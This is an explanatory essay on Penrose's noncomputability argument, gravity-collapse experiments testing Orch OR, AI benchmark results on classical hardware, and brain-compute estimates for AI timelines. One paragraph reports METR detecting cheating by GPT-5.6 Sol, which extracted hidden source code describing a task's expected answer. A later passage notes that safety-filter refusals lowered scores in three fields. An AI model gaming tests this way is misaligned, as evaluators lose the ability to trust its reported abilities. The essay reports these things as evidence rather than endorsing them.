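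In Diósi's version, the outcome of the collapse is random. To imitate it, AI would need only random numbers, which ordinary computers already have. So even if experiments showed that gravity collapses superpositions, Penrose would still need evidence that the outcomes follow a pattern that no algorithm can produce and that the brain can use.

Penrose also accepts that a fairly simple kind of noncomputable physics would not be enough to explain understanding. Logicians study imaginary computers with an oracle, a component that correctly answers every question about whether an ordinary program stops. The Gödel argument applies to these machines too, because anyone who knew that such a machine was sound could see a truth it couldn't prove. Penrose concludes that the missing theory must go beyond a whole hierarchy of oracles, and that understanding is very mysterious. A simpler explanation is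 that the argument shows that no precisely defined reasoner, computer or not, can prove its own soundness.

Maudlin objects to the move from mathematics to physics for another reason. Planets don't calculate their orbits, yet computable laws describe their motion. Similarly, even if mathematicians don't reason by following an algorithm, the particles in their brains could obey laws that a computer can simulate.

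### The Gran Sasso experiment

Testing objective reduction directly would mean putting a fairly heavy object in superposition and measuring how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and others proposed using a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 thousandths of a second if objective reduction occurs. Nobody has done the experiment, because ordinary decoherence is hard to prevent for that long. The heaviest molecules shown to interfere by 2019 weighed about 10⁻²³ kilograms.

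Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for a side effect of collapse instead. If collapses occur at random, as in Diósi's theory, they constantly give particles tiny kicks. Electrically charged particles emit light when kicked, so all matter should give off faint X-rays and gamma rays. Researchers can look for this light without putting anything in superposition.

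The amount of light depends on *R*₀, the length over which a particle's mass is spread out. Without some spread, the formula for *E*_G gives infinity and every superposition collapses immediately. A smaller *R*₀ means stronger kicks and more light. If *R*₀ were about the size of an atomic nucleus, the kicks would heat a gas by roughly nine degrees a day. Diósi left *R*₀ for experiments to determine. Penrose proposed that it equals the spread of the particle's own quantum state, which for a nucleus in the cold germanium crystal used in the experiment is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

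The researchers put the crystal in a laboratory under Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks all but about a millionth of cosmic radiation. Lead and copper shielded the detector. In about 62 days, it recorded 576 photons in the chosen energy range, while a simulation of known radioactive sources predicted 506.

The expected number of detected photons from collapse was 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/*R*₀³, with *R*₀ in metres. Penrose's value of *R*₀ for germanium, applied to the whole apparatus, gives about 144,000 photons. The extra 70 photons are far fewer than that, and could come from imperfections in the simulation. The researchers concluded that *R*₀ must be greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

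Other detectors have since set stronger limits. The table gives all of them in the same mathematical convention, at 95% confidence or probability.

| Experiment | Detector material | Amount of data | Photon energy (keV) | *R*₀ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium | 62 days | 1,000–3,800 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | Enriched germanium | 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
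| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon | 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

### Which version the experiments exclude

Donadi and colleagues wrote that their result ruled out Penrose's proposal in its present formulation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and two other members of the original team, now describe the result more narrowly. The experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's random kicks with Penrose's value of *R*₀. It did not test the lifetime formula, because Penrose never specified how collapse happens and his argument doesn't predict light.

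Diósi's theory also remains viable if *R*₀ is larger than the XENONnT limit. The kicks may also lack the high frequencies needed to produce energetic photons, which would make *R*₀ harder to determine with these detectors, but anyone proposing such a theory would have to specify the frequencies and test it against other experiments. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a model of gravitational collapse with no random kicks and no emitted light, so the limits don't apply to it.

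According to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022), a team led by Catalina Curceanu concluded from the Gran Sasso result that Orch OR is "highly implausible" when based on the simplest model of gravitational collapse. A larger *R*₀ makes *E*_G smaller, so a superposition must include more tubulins to collapse in time. If each nucleus moves by about its own width, around 4 × 10²³ tubulins are required. Hameroff and Penrose's figures of about a billion tubulins per neuron and 10¹¹ neurons give 10²⁰ in an entire brain, about 4,000 times too few. The Wigner Research Centre for Physics notes that the researchers left open whether a modified theory of collapse could work.

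McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, agrees that the experiment refuted this variant but says that nobody had advocated it and that it contradicts Hameroff and Penrose's views. He is right that Hameroff and Penrose never committed to Diósi's full theory, but the variant was still a reasonable target. In 1996, Penrose called a version of Diósi's proposal with an adjustable length "extremely close" to his own, and Donadi and colleagues cite a 2019 paper co-written by Penrose that explicitly assumes random collapse.

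None of these experiments looked for noncomputability. Even if someone confirmed the lifetime formula with a mirror, the outcomes could still be random. Penrose acknowledges that no experiment could directly show that nature is noncomputable, just as none can directly show that it is deterministic. Physicists would have to confirm a theory in other ways and then prove that its equations are noncomputable. They can't attempt that proof until someone writes the equations down.

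### Lookup tables and finite conversations

Even if the brain uses noncomputable physics, a computer might still reproduce what people do. Maudlin points out that Penrose could not understand a question that took 100,000 years to pronounce. The number of conversations he could have is therefore finite, and a computer could in principle store his response at every point in each of them. Such a lookup table would behave exactly like him without understanding anything.

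Penrose replies that any finite set of observations could come from a lookup table, so Maudlin's objection would also stop scientists from learning about physical laws from behaviour. The table would also need exponentially more storage than the person it imitated, and whoever filled in the answers about mathematics would need the understanding that the table was meant to replace.

In practice, a table of conversations would be too large to store. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Aaronson, who uses a table covering five minutes of conversation to raise a puzzle about consciousness, notes that it would not fit in the observable universe.

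Maudlin's argument still shows that noncomputability alone can't rule out a program with human-level performance. A noncomputable problem has infinitely many cases, and for any finite set of them some program gives all the right answers. For AI, such a program would also have to be small and fast enough to use, and someone would have to be able to find it.

The halting problem shows how different these requirements are. There are about 10³⁰ programs 100 bits long. A table recording which of them eventually stop would have about 10³⁰ entries, but the same information fits in 101 bits, which can store the number of programs that stop. Given that number, a computer could run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and the rest would run forever. This method needs almost no stored information, but it could take longer than the age of the universe, and no general procedure can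 find the number in advance.

A small, fast program may still match human intelligence if people don't need the full power of the noncomputable process. Maudlin imagines a mathematician whose brain can check every whole number and confirm that each is the sum of four squares. A computer can't complete an infinite search, but it can reach the same conclusion by checking an ordinary proof. Real mathematicians publish finite proofs, which computers can check once someone has written them out in full. A noncomputable process might help people discover proofs, but a program could find many of the same proofs by searching or by learning from examples.

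Penrose wrote in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding, and that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy-flowing, intelligent-sounding conversation. Language models on classical computers now hold such conversations, including about mathematics. This counts against his prediction about conversation, but his claim about questioning is harder to refute because he set no limit on how long the questioning might take.

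Chalmers also replied in 2010 that if the brain uses a noncomputable physical process, engineers could build artificial systems that use it too. Brains develop from ordinary matter, so there is no obvious reason why only biological tissue could use the process. This is a good answer to the claim that AI of any kind is impossible, but it doesn't show that classical computers could match human intelligence. Engineers would also need to know what the process is before they could build such a system.

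## What AI systems on classical hardware already show

If a classical computer performs a task as well as people do, at an affordable cost, the task doesn't need a quantum speedup, even if the brain uses quantum states for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reasons similarly in *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes recent results in research mathematics as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to the field. Such a proof covers only the tasks tested. The system also has to handle new cases, because retrieving stored answers shows little about how hard they are to find.

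An AI system's failure at a task doesn't prove that classical computers can't do it. The system may have had too little training data, a small budget or a poor way of keeping notes. For example, in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another, so the low scores in March weren't due to a missing quantum process.

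### Research mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for something classical machines can't do, because Penrose chose it as his main example of an ability beyond any algorithm, and computers can check many of the answers.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 43 problems written by mathematicians, some of which would take a specialist several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can run short programs and may read and write up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It submits a definite answer, such as a number, and doesn't have to prove it. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed the 42% of FrontierMath problems that contained errors.

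OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 as 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI reported the score itself, paid for FrontierMath, and can see many of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the earlier version, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. The June update removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of those 20 remain. If the arrangement hasn't changed, Astra solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never seen.

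Unsolved problems make a harder test because their solutions can't be in the training data. Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult open problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, and built a test from 68 of them. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. It has no internet access and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

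On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that Astra had solved two of the 68 problems and four other leading models had solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The Lean requirement makes the test harder. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

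Many of those solutions came from a single release. On 6 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it tried. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Only 127 of the solved problems came with code that a computer could check. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for ten and didn't disclose which problems the model had failed to solve. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counted 722 manuscripts, of which OpenAI had withdrawn three, none with a Lean proof.

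Even a Lean proof needs a human to check that it proves what the paper claims. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different route. On 26 October OpenAI made three more claims, including a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well founded. A committee of five physicists is withholding that proof until they are convinced it is correct, so for now the proof is weak evidence.

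In another of the October claims, OpenAI says its model has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that a standard kind of logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices takes at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. If the disproof holds up, there are classical methods that solve these puzzles with δ as close to zero as anyone likes. On large enough puzzles, they would beat any quantum search whose exponent is a fixed fraction of *n*, as it is in Grover's algorithm, but those puzzles could be far larger than any that a person or a computer will ever face.

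The checked results are enough to show that a classical program can find proofs that mathematicians had looked for and missed, even if some of the other results turn out to be wrong. This makes Penrose's claim about what people can know in principle much less important for AI, though it doesn't refute the claim. But people chose the problems, so the results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to ask good questions.

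### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test built to exclude prior knowledge. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to six keys or select a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels, which combine more and more of what the player has learned. To rule out success by luck, the designers tried up to a million random moves and required that these solve no level after the first.

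The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, which penalises trial and error. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished, so people who gave up don't make the baseline easier to beat.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. In a run at its highest effort setting, Astra scored 98.6%, taking fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7%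 fewer per level on average.

The two scores differ because of how the system stored its intermediate work. The lower one is better for comparing companies, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism of the higher one for that reason. But the higher score matters more for the question of quantum speedup, because all the supporting software is classical too.

The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Companies can also train models on many similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier tests, because a Gemini model used the tests' standard colour codes without being given them. The scored ARC-AGI-3 games are private, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

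### Long tasks and the limits of measurement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to the model's success rate. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

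Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the rise in this horizon from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Claude solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left too few failures to show where its abilities ended.

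Cheating can also make a model's abilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

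*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that METR published on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

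The uncertainty matters less for the existence argument than for forecasting. Even at the bottom of Claude's range, a classical system can complete about half of a set of programming tasks that take a skilled person five hours. A classical method can therefore often replace whatever programmers' brains do during those five hours.

### Work that is hard to score

Critics object that tests like these miss the abilities that matter most. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, never involved working with other agents and rarely penalized mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

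Evidence from open-ended work supports them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

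Professional work shows a similar gap. On 2 November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced a test in *GDPx* (2026) that covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the test, adds that each task had an eight-hour limit and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters, which make models refuse some requests, lowered scores in three fields. With those fields excluded, GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first. To know how far the models are from human performance, researchers would also need to give professionals the same tasks with the same time limit.

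Small error rates add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. Models also often guess when they lack the knowledge to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate was 51% for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

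AI systems are also weak at physical skills. Robots work well in factories arranged around them, but they are much less dependable than people at handling unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar home. None of the results above measures physical skill. ARC-AGI-3, for example, waits for the player between moves so that reflexes don't matter.

These weaknesses have ordinary explanations. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success, works best when a computer can check success immediately. A computer can check code and proofs this way, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worthwhile. Robots also have no body of training data comparable to the text that language models learn from, and collecting physical experience is slow.

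A quantum explanation of AI's weaknesses in judgement and dexterity would have to identify a computation that those skills require and mathematics doesn't. None of the theories discussed so far does this. Penrose's theory suggests almost the reverse, since he expected machines to fall short in mathematical understanding. The weaknesses also don't look like the learning tasks built on codebreaking, where an efficient classical learner stays close to chance however much data it has. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, fell sharply from one model to the next, though both ran on classical hardware.

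AI systems can also do open-ended research with people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation published on 5 November. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control, so this shows that classical AI can do much of the work in a research project, but not whether it could do the rest.

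### Learning from text that people wrote

Language models learn from text written by people. If human brains use quantum computation, that text contains its results, and a model might depend on discoveries that no classical system could have made. On this view, the success of AI shows only that a classical computer can copy the results of quantum computation.

The objection doesn't affect the conclusion about performance. Once trained, the model is a classical program that solves new cases by itself. If it does so as well as people, a classical algorithm for the task exists and an affordable computer can run it. Running the algorithm doesn't require human text, even if finding it did. People depend on earlier generations in the same way, since few mathematicians could have invented calculus alone.

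A narrower version of the objection, that classical systems can learn what people already know but can't discover anything fundamentally new, is harder to answer. The Erdős results count against it, because no human proof existed for the model to copy. The model still used concepts and techniques that people had developed, so a defender of the objection could say that it only recombined them. But most published mathematics combines existing techniques too, and the defender would have to specify in advance what kind of discovery should be impossible.

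Game-playing programs offer a cleaner test because some learn without examples from human brains, which might rely on quantum effects. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and games against itself. It soon won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had learned partly from human games and had defeated a world champion. However, Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and nobody has trained a system with broad abilities in this way. The experiment shows that classical systems can reach superhuman skill in one demanding game without human examples, but it doesn't show that they could rediscover language or science.

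### The data a child needs

A child hears or reads very roughly 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many. Companies now rarely publish such figures for their leading models.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in learning ability. Llama learned to program, to write in several languages, and to recall facts about medicine, law and thousands of other subjects, which no teenager has done. Developers also have little reason to use less data when text is so easy to get. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge limited training text to at most 100 million words. They reported that, on the contest's language tests, the best entries in 2023 beat some models trained on trillions of words. Those entries were still far less capable overall than today's leading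 systems.

Children also learn from much more than words. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres. If each carried one byte a second, a child who had been awake for 16,000 hours, roughly the first four years of life, would have received about 10¹⁴ bytes. Llama's training text was about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children still learn to speak, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

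Evolution probably accounts for more. Genes guide the wiring of a newborn's brain and direct its attention towards faces and voices. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify every connection, but enough to encode good rules for learning. Children also choose what to explore and get answers to their own questions, whereas a language model in its first stage of training mostly processes text in the order it is given.

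The theorem on quantum examples counts against a quantum explanation, because it shows that in the general case such examples reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor. A factor of 100,000 is technically a constant, but nothing in the theorem suggests one so large, and the senses supply classical examples anyway. Human learning could have a special structure that makes it an exception, but nobody has identified one, while the classical explanations rely on processes that certainly exist.

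ARC-AGI-3 also shows that the gap depends on whether one counts earlier learning. After its enormous training, Astra learned most levels of the new games in fewer actions than people needed. People also come to a new game with years of experience and an evolved brain, so the test compares how quickly two experienced learners adapt. On that measure, the classical system no longer seems to be at a disadvantage.

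### The energy a brain uses

The brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest AI data centres draw up to about a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains. But each data centre can serve millions of people, so it is fairer to compare the energy used for a particular job.

| Job | Human brain | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years | About 21,600 megawatt-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model |
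| Answering a typical question | 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds | 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini text prompt in 2025 |

The training figure counts only the chips, based on Meta's report of about 31 million chip-hours at 700 watts per chip. The figure for Gemini is Google's own estimate and includes cooling. Long reasoning tasks use far more energy. ARC Prize calculates that powering a brain through a 90-minute session of its games would take about 0.6 cents of electricity. Astra's best run cost $18,817 at OpenAI's prices, enough to pay human testers for about 1,470 attempts at a game before bonuses. Those prices also cover chips, staff and profit, so they are a poor measure of energy use.

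A rough calculation shows where the difference in learning comes from. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on a signal about once a second, the brain handles 6 × 10²² signals in 20 years and uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. Training Llama took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations at 2 × 10⁻¹² joules each. That is about 600 times as many operations as the brain's signals, with each operation using about ten times as much energy as a signal. These ratios are only a guide, because a synaptic signal is not the same as an arithmetic operation.

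On this estimate, most of the gap comes from the number of operations, which is large mainly because the model processes so much text. Familiar engineering differences explain the rest. Computer chips spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processors, while synapses store information where the brain uses it. Neurons also save energy by not firing most of the time.

The brain's energy efficiency is not evidence of quantum computation, because a classical device could in principle use far less energy than the brain does. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound known as Landauer's limit. The brain's estimated energy use per synaptic signal is tens of millions of times greater.

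### Simulations of a fly's brain

AI systems show what classical machines can do, but they are poor evidence about how brains work. Simulations based on a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, test more directly whether a classical model is enough to explain what a brain does.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the adult fruit fly and about 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of their connection, and the chemical the first neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. All neurons follow the same simple equations, and the researchers adjusted essentially one number, the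 effect of a single synapse.

They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. The model predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to extend its proboscis and feed. The researchers tested predictions in living flies by switching neurons on with light or silencing them. The model also predicted how bitter tastes suppress feeding and which neurons make a fly groom its antennae. More than 90% of the predictions that the researchers could check agreed with experiments.

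Lappalainen and colleagues, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), built a simulated network of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. The connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, fixed which cells were connected, but not the strength of each connection or how quickly each cell responded. They set these 734 unknown values by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using recordings from real neurons. The trained network predicted which cells respond to light or dark and which detect movement in a particular direction, in agreement with 26 earlier studies.

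These successes count against any theory in which ordinary neural signalling depends on quantum computation inside each neuron. Fly neurons also contain microtubules, but neither model includes what happens inside them. The evidence is weaker against theories that limit quantum effects to consciousness or to abilities that flies lack. Fitting a model's adjustable values could also partly make up for a process it leaves out, although Shiu's model has very few such values.

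A wiring diagram isn't always enough to predict how neurons will respond to one another. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of the others. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that travel beyond their synapses. A better simulation would have to include those molecules, which would add ordinary chemistry to the model but no quantum computation.

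## What a quantum brain would mean for AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. Some forecasters estimate the brain's computing power and predict when computers will match it. Others extrapolate from past improvements in AI performance, or estimate when engineers could copy a brain in software. If the brain turned out to run quantum computations, forecasts about copying it would need the most revision, and forecasts based on AI performance would need the least.

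### Estimates of the brain's computing power

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much ordinary computation is enough to perform any cognitive task the brain performs, measured in floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He also warned that little of his evidence was conclusive and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus.

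One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass through synapses. If 10¹⁵ synapses each pass on one signal a second, and reproducing a signal takes 100 operations, the total is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found totals between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible. If neurons also computed with quantum states, this count would leave out that computation, which might take the most computing power to reproduce.

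Another method is to find a program that does roughly the job of one part of the brain and scale up the computing power it uses. An image classifier that labels ten pictures a second, about as fast as people recognise them, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In one version, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 to allow for the classifier's weaknesses and treats the result as 1% of the visual cortex's work. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Quantum processing in the visual cortex would not undermine the comparison, because it depends only on how well the classical program recognises pictures compared with people. But the scaling works only if the rest of the brain is no harder to replace.

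His third method starts from the brain's energy use. Under Landauer's limit, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If one FLOP can replace any useful step that erases a bit, matching the brain takes no more than that many FLOP/s. This reasoning fails for a quantum computer because quantum operations are reversible until a measurement, so they can in principle avoid erasing anything. Reproducing one operation on *n* entangled qubits on a classical computer can also mean updating 2ⁿ amplitudes.

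Carlsmith considers only non-quantum computers and leaves quantum dynamics out of his estimates. In an endnote, he cites Penrose and Hameroff, as well as Fisher, as proponents of quantum processing in the brain, and he also cites papers by Tegmark and Litt. He assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer can perform every task in question, and lists Penrose among those who disagree. His "under 10%" therefore applies to a brain that computes classically, and is not an estimate of how likely the brain is to do so.

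Even for a classical brain, the estimate is of how much computation would be enough, which can be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an existing bridge to learn how many would suffice for a new one. If the old bridge is steel, the builder also has to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. For a quantum brain, the extra computation needed on a classical computer could range from trivial to exponential, depending on the algorithm.

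These estimates affect timelines mainly through training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures to estimate when training human-level AI would become affordable. A higher estimate for the brain would also raise the estimated computation needed for training, since training a system involves running it many times.

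Even without quantum effects, neuroscientists disagree enormously about how much computation it would take to match the brain. In a conversation recorded in notes by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, Konrad Kording said that a neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer neural network, which would bring the requirement to about 10²⁰ multiplications a second. He saw a gap of about ten orders of magnitude between different approaches.

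In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Dettmers (2015) estimated the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, including processing inside neurons. He argued that proteins handle a lot of information even in neurons that aren't firing. He concluded that a technological singularity, meaning a runaway acceleration of progress, was unlikely this century. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* disputes his claim that the brain needs at least that much computation, but doesn't address his separate argument that computer hardware will stop improving fast enough. Neither position relies on qubits in the brain.

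### Counting operations in microtubules

Hameroff gets a much larger number by treating each tubulin as a switch. In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose assume that a neuron contains 10⁹ tubulins, each switching between two states 10⁷ times a second. This gives 10¹⁶ operations a second for one neuron, which is also their figure for the whole brain when they count signals at synapses. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives

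10⁹ × 10⁷ × 10¹¹ = 10²⁷ operations a second.

Hameroff has used lower figures elsewhere. The New Atlantis reported that he told the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that the brain performs 10²⁵ operations a second. In the Skeptiko interview *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he assumed 10⁸ tubulins per neuron and got 10²⁶ operations a second. He said this pushed the goalpost for AI far into the future "without even bringing in the quantum business".

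That remark is accurate, because the calculation treats every tubulin as an ordinary bit and includes no quantum speedup. A classical computer with enough switches could do the same work.

The count comes from Hameroff's earlier, classical work. According to a profile on Singularity Weblog, his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* ended with a vision of downloading human consciousness into large arrays of microtubules. He later decided that computation alone could not explain experience and began working with Penrose on quantum computation. Hameroff and Penrose say that classical processing in microtubules cannot explain consciousness. They added quantum mechanics to explain it, but kept the classical count as evidence of the brain's capacity.

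Even taken at face value, 10²⁷ would delay AI by less than one might expect. A 2025 survey by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown about 2.5-fold a year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate of growth, the time needed to reach a target of *F* operations a second is

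ln(*F* / (2 × 10²⁰)) / ln 2.5 years.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Years after March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | Already passed |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| Hameroff at the Singularity Summit | 10²⁵ | 12 |
| Hameroff in the Skeptiko interview | 10²⁶ | 14 |
| Hameroff and Penrose's figures, multiplied out | 10²⁷ | 17 |

The trend would reach the last row in about 2042, but it is unlikely to last that long. Pilz and colleagues also found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year, and Colossus needed 300 megawatts. After another 17 years of doubling, a single machine would need about 39 terawatts, roughly twice humanity's current total rate of energy use. If power stayed at 300 megawatts and only efficiency improved, by the remaining factor of 1.25 a year, reaching 10²⁷ would take almost 70 years.

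A more basic problem with the figure is the brain's energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, so at 10²⁷ operations a second, each operation could use only 2 × 10⁻²⁶ joules. That is about 150,000 times less than Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If every operation erased one bit, the brain would need at least 3 megawatts. Nearly all the switching counted as operations would therefore have to be reversible, or be random motion that processes no information. Hameroff could answer that quantum operations are reversible, but he would then have to defend a quantum computation instead of the classical count.

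Another objection, from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), is that calculations like this assign so much computing power to structures inside neurons that a large brain seems unnecessary, especially as neurons use a lot of energy. Hameroff and Penrose's figures give one neuron as much capacity as the usual estimate gives a whole brain. A defender of these figures could reply that a single neuron has too few inputs and outputs to use all that capacity. But then much of it would make no difference to behaviour, and an AI could do without it.

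So the 17 years apply only if an AI has to reproduce every switch. If only one switch in a million affected what a person does, the target would fall from 10²⁷ to 10²¹, the same as Dettmers's.

### Forecasts from AI performance

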